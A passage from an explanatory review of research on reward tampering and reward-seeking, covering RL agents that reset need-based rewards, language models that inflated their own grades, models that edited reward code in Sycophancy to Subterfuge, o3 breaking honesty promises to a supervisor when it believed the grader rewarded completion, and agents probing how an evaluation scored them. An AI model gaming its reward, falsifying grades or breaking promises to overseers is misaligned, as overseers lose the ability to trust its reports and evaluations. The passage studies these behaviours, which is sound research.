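The need-based reward was useful as long as agents could not reset it. In the same setting, agents with the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the need-based reward raised this to all 20, but also letting agents reset it lowered the number to 1. A designer who is unsure whether an agent can tamper with such a signal may do better to leave it out.

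Metoyer tested one algorithm, PPO, on two small tasks, mostly with one configuration. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to act randomly, which could matter a great deal for agents whose behaviour stayed almost random. Trained agents do find tampering when it yields more reward. Metoyer cites a cleaning gridworld by Hilda Osei in which a deep Q-network gamed a cheap sensor for nearly the maximum reward and never achieved the real objective.

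A designer might try to avoid the problem by selecting a reward function based on how well agents perform with it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this approach with 1,560 training runs. Each candidate reward had four needs, for new views, pickups, drops, and opening or closing things. The search adjusted the weight of each need, how much an event relieved it, and how fast it grew back. Agents trained with the selected reward also did better on a task outside the search than agents trained with the task reward alone.

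Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with this reward and gave them a free action that reset their needs. Their average success rate over all of training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below that of agents with only the task reward. No agent could reset its needs during the search, so the search did not penalize candidate rewards that were easy to exploit in this way.

### Language models that grade themselves

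*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes language models that inflated their own grades without needing a special button. David Africa and Hans Ting, who trained the models, also prove when such manipulation yields more observed reward than honest work. They assume that one action is always available and always produces an observed reward of 1, and that honest work produces at most r on average, where r is below 1. An agent that works honestly for one step before manipulating therefore loses at least 1 − r on average, just as the cleaning robot lost 0.2 by cleaning once before covering its sensor.

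The models summarised news articles, judged whether film reviews were positive, and did single-digit arithmetic. Africa and Ting trained them for 500 rounds with a basic policy gradient method. When the grades set the reward, they exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 on film reviews, far less than on summaries. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work has a lower expected reward on ambiguous tasks, which makes the certain reward more attractive.

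One of the models, Mistral-7B, still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while it inflated its grades. The answer and the grade are separate parts of its output, so it could answer correctly and still falsify the grade, just as a robot could clean the floor and also set its delusion box to "clean". Africa and Ting think capable models may treat the two as additional sources of reward. But only the grade counted as reward in this condition, so a correct answer earned the model nothing. Its remaining accuracy looks more like an ability it had not yet lost in training.

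The experiment confirms that models can learn a simple form of tampering during training when every answer gives them the opportunity. High grades led to high rewards, so the algorithm made high grades more common, as both the proof and Turner's account predict. This does not show that the models wanted reward.

### Language models that know about graders

Unlike Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, language models are trained on text about reward, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he originally argued.

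In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested how far such behaviour might go. They trained models in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, then gave them access to the code that computed their own reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* cites the result as evidence that models can generalise from gaming to tampering with their reward, though the models in the experiment did so in well under one per cent of trials.

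In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that a model trained to openly hack its rewards also behaves worse in situations unlike its training. The paper adds that designers can partly prevent this with prompts that narrow the gap between the behaviour they intend and the behaviour they reward, though the model may still generalise badly.

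Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether a model follows its developers' intentions or its grader's judgement. Both motives lead to the same actions wherever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers couldn't tell them apart by observing the model's ordinary behaviour. Instead, they changed what the model believed about the grader by training two copies of it on different sets of artificial documents. One set implied that the grader rewards a certain behaviour, and the other implied the opposite. The more the copies' behaviour differs afterwards, the more it depends on what the model thinks the grader rewards.

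If they had stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

In one test, two versions of OpenAI's o3 had each promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. Both came from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

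| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's style preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents set users against developers and left out the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. In a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, training to hack rewards raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

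These results count against the simplest version of Turner's account. A model that had only acquired habits of completing tasks would have broken its promise about equally often regardless of what it believed about the grader. But the behaviour of the later version of o3 depended on its belief, as we would expect under Cohen's first two assumptions. The results also fit Byrnes's account if training attached value to the concept of the grader's approval.

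These results do not show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues the grader's approval only to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. The strength of the trend also varied between tests, and models with safety training might behave differently. In the promise test, the model did what it believed the grader would reward and did not interfere with the grader, so the test does not show whether it would also falsify the grader's verdict.

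In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents in a security evaluation had tried to find out how the evaluation scored them. Finding this out changes only the agents' beliefs and leaves the scoring mechanism intact, so it is not tampering by the definitions in the agent-environment model. In Cohen's argument, learning where the reward comes from is the step before tampering, but an agent can learn this without going on to tamper.
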